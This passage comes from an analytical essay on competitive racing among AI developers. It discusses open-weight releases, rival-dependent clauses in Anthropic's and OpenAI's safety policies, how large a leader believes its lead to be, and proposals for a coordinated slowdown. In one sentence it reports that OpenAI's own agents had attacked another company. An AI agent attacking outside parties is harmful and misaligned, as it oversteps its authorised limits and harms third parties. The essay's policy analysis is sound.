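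This fits much of what companies do. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* reports that in July 2026 the five most-used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, were all Chinese and open-weight. The American start-up Thinking Machines had just released an open-weight model too. Meta published the weights of its Llama models for years, then kept those of the stronger Muse Spark private.

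There are other explanations, though. Nvidia is expanding its family of open models because it expects them to increase demand for its chips, according to Axios. Bostrom had described this motive more generally, writing that a company can profit from giving an idea away if it owns something that the idea makes more valuable. Low prices also attract customers whatever a company's position in the race. Mozilla's chief technology officer told Axios that cheaper models can cost up to 50 times less for routine work.

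Mladenovic and colleagues measure the benefit to society as total scientific progress, and their payoffs include no risk of disaster. But in their model, the second-best developer publishes only if doing so brings it closer to the leader, and in *Racing to the Precipice* a smaller lead makes the leader less careful. By the same reasoning, if a developer further back publishes, the leader becomes less careful only if the runner-up gains more than the leader does.

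### Company policies that depend on rivals

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out how the company manages the risks of more capable models. Version 3.0, in effect since 24 February 2026, dropped the company's pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

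The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allowed the company to relax its safeguards if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable ones. OpenAI would first have to confirm that this had happened and judge that relaxing them wouldn't meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm. It would also have to announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

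Under Anthropic's rule, a follower matters if it comes close to Anthropic, while under OpenAI's, a follower could be many months behind and still matter if it released something dangerous enough. A paper that helped an open-weight developer reach that level sooner could allow OpenAI to relax its safeguards earlier.

Anthropic's clause closely resembles what Bostrom predicted, but it describes what the company would do. It doesn't show that Anthropic has ever skipped a precaution because a follower caught up. Anthropic also changed the policy five months before Kimi K3 appeared, when its closest competitors were other American companies. If their models were nearly as capable as Anthropic's, it had no significant lead regardless of what Moonshot did.

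Better evidence would be a record of a company shortening a planned test after learning that a rival was closer than it had thought. Even then, the company might have had other reasons, such as pressure from investors or a test that was going well.

### How large the lead looks

In these models, how safely the leader acts depends on how large it believes its lead is. In May 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said China was six to twelve months behind the United States in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. Ten weeks later, Moonshot released Kimi K3, which rivalled Anthropic's Fable and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 on important benchmarks. Axios presents this as a sign of how quickly an American lead can shrink.

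But Amodei was talking about cyber capabilities, and the benchmarks mostly measured other skills. K3 probably lagged by no more than five or six months in cyber capabilities, so his estimate may have been slightly too high, but the model's launch didn't show that the lead had disappeared.

A leader's mistaken impression of its lead could still be harmful. Suppose its true lead is 0.6, but it believes the lead is only 0.3 because of a follower's impressive benchmark scores. With full hostility, it would choose a safety level of 0.3 and accept a 70% chance of disaster when 40% would have been enough to stay ahead. Accurate tests of followers' models could therefore make a leader more careful, or less careful if they showed that a follower was closer than the leader had believed.

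### The calls to slow down

In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026, Amodei proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the industry coordinate the pace of progress, and that governments cooperate internationally. Anthropic committed to the first step on its own. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed with the general aim and promised to match that commitment, and Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right" (Yeni Şafak, *Top AI leaders back Amodei's call to slow frontier development*, 2026).

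Mark Zuckerberg, however, implied that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary and pointed out that Meta had already delayed a model itself (ETV Bharat, *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*, 2026).

Anthropic and OpenAI committed to the step that delays them little and left slowing down to be agreed with others. The race models predict this choice, because a company that slows down alone gives up part of its lead. The choice is also consistent with wanting good publicity or hoping that an agreement would hold back competitors. The companies' public statements aren't enough to determine which motive mattered most.

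Some companies slowed down without an agreement. OpenAI paused part of its reinforcement-learning training for two weeks in the summer, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). In September it shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal safety tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). Zhipu, a follower, held back GLM-5.3's weights for about two weeks.

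These cases count against the strongest version of Bostrom's argument, that close competition makes pausing impossible. They are weaker evidence about a pause as long as the six months of safety work in his example. A company loses little of its lead in two weeks, and OpenAI acted after its own agents had attacked another company, so it may have paused because the danger had become obvious.

A coordinated slowdown would make the followers' lag much more important. While OpenAI and Anthropic race each other, each is mainly worried about the other. If they agreed to slow down together, they could wait only until someone outside the agreement caught up. If they planned four extra months of testing and the nearest outsider was five months behind, they could finish with a month to spare. But a release that saved the outsider two months would let it catch up a month before the tests were complete.

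The companies could avoid this problem by bringing the outsider into the agreement, which is one reason to want international cooperation. That would be easier with a few large companies, such as Moonshot and Zhipu, than with every group that could build on a published method. A release that helps many small developers could make a slowdown harder to negotiate, even if none comes close to the frontier, because the leaders would have more potential rivals to watch and persuade.
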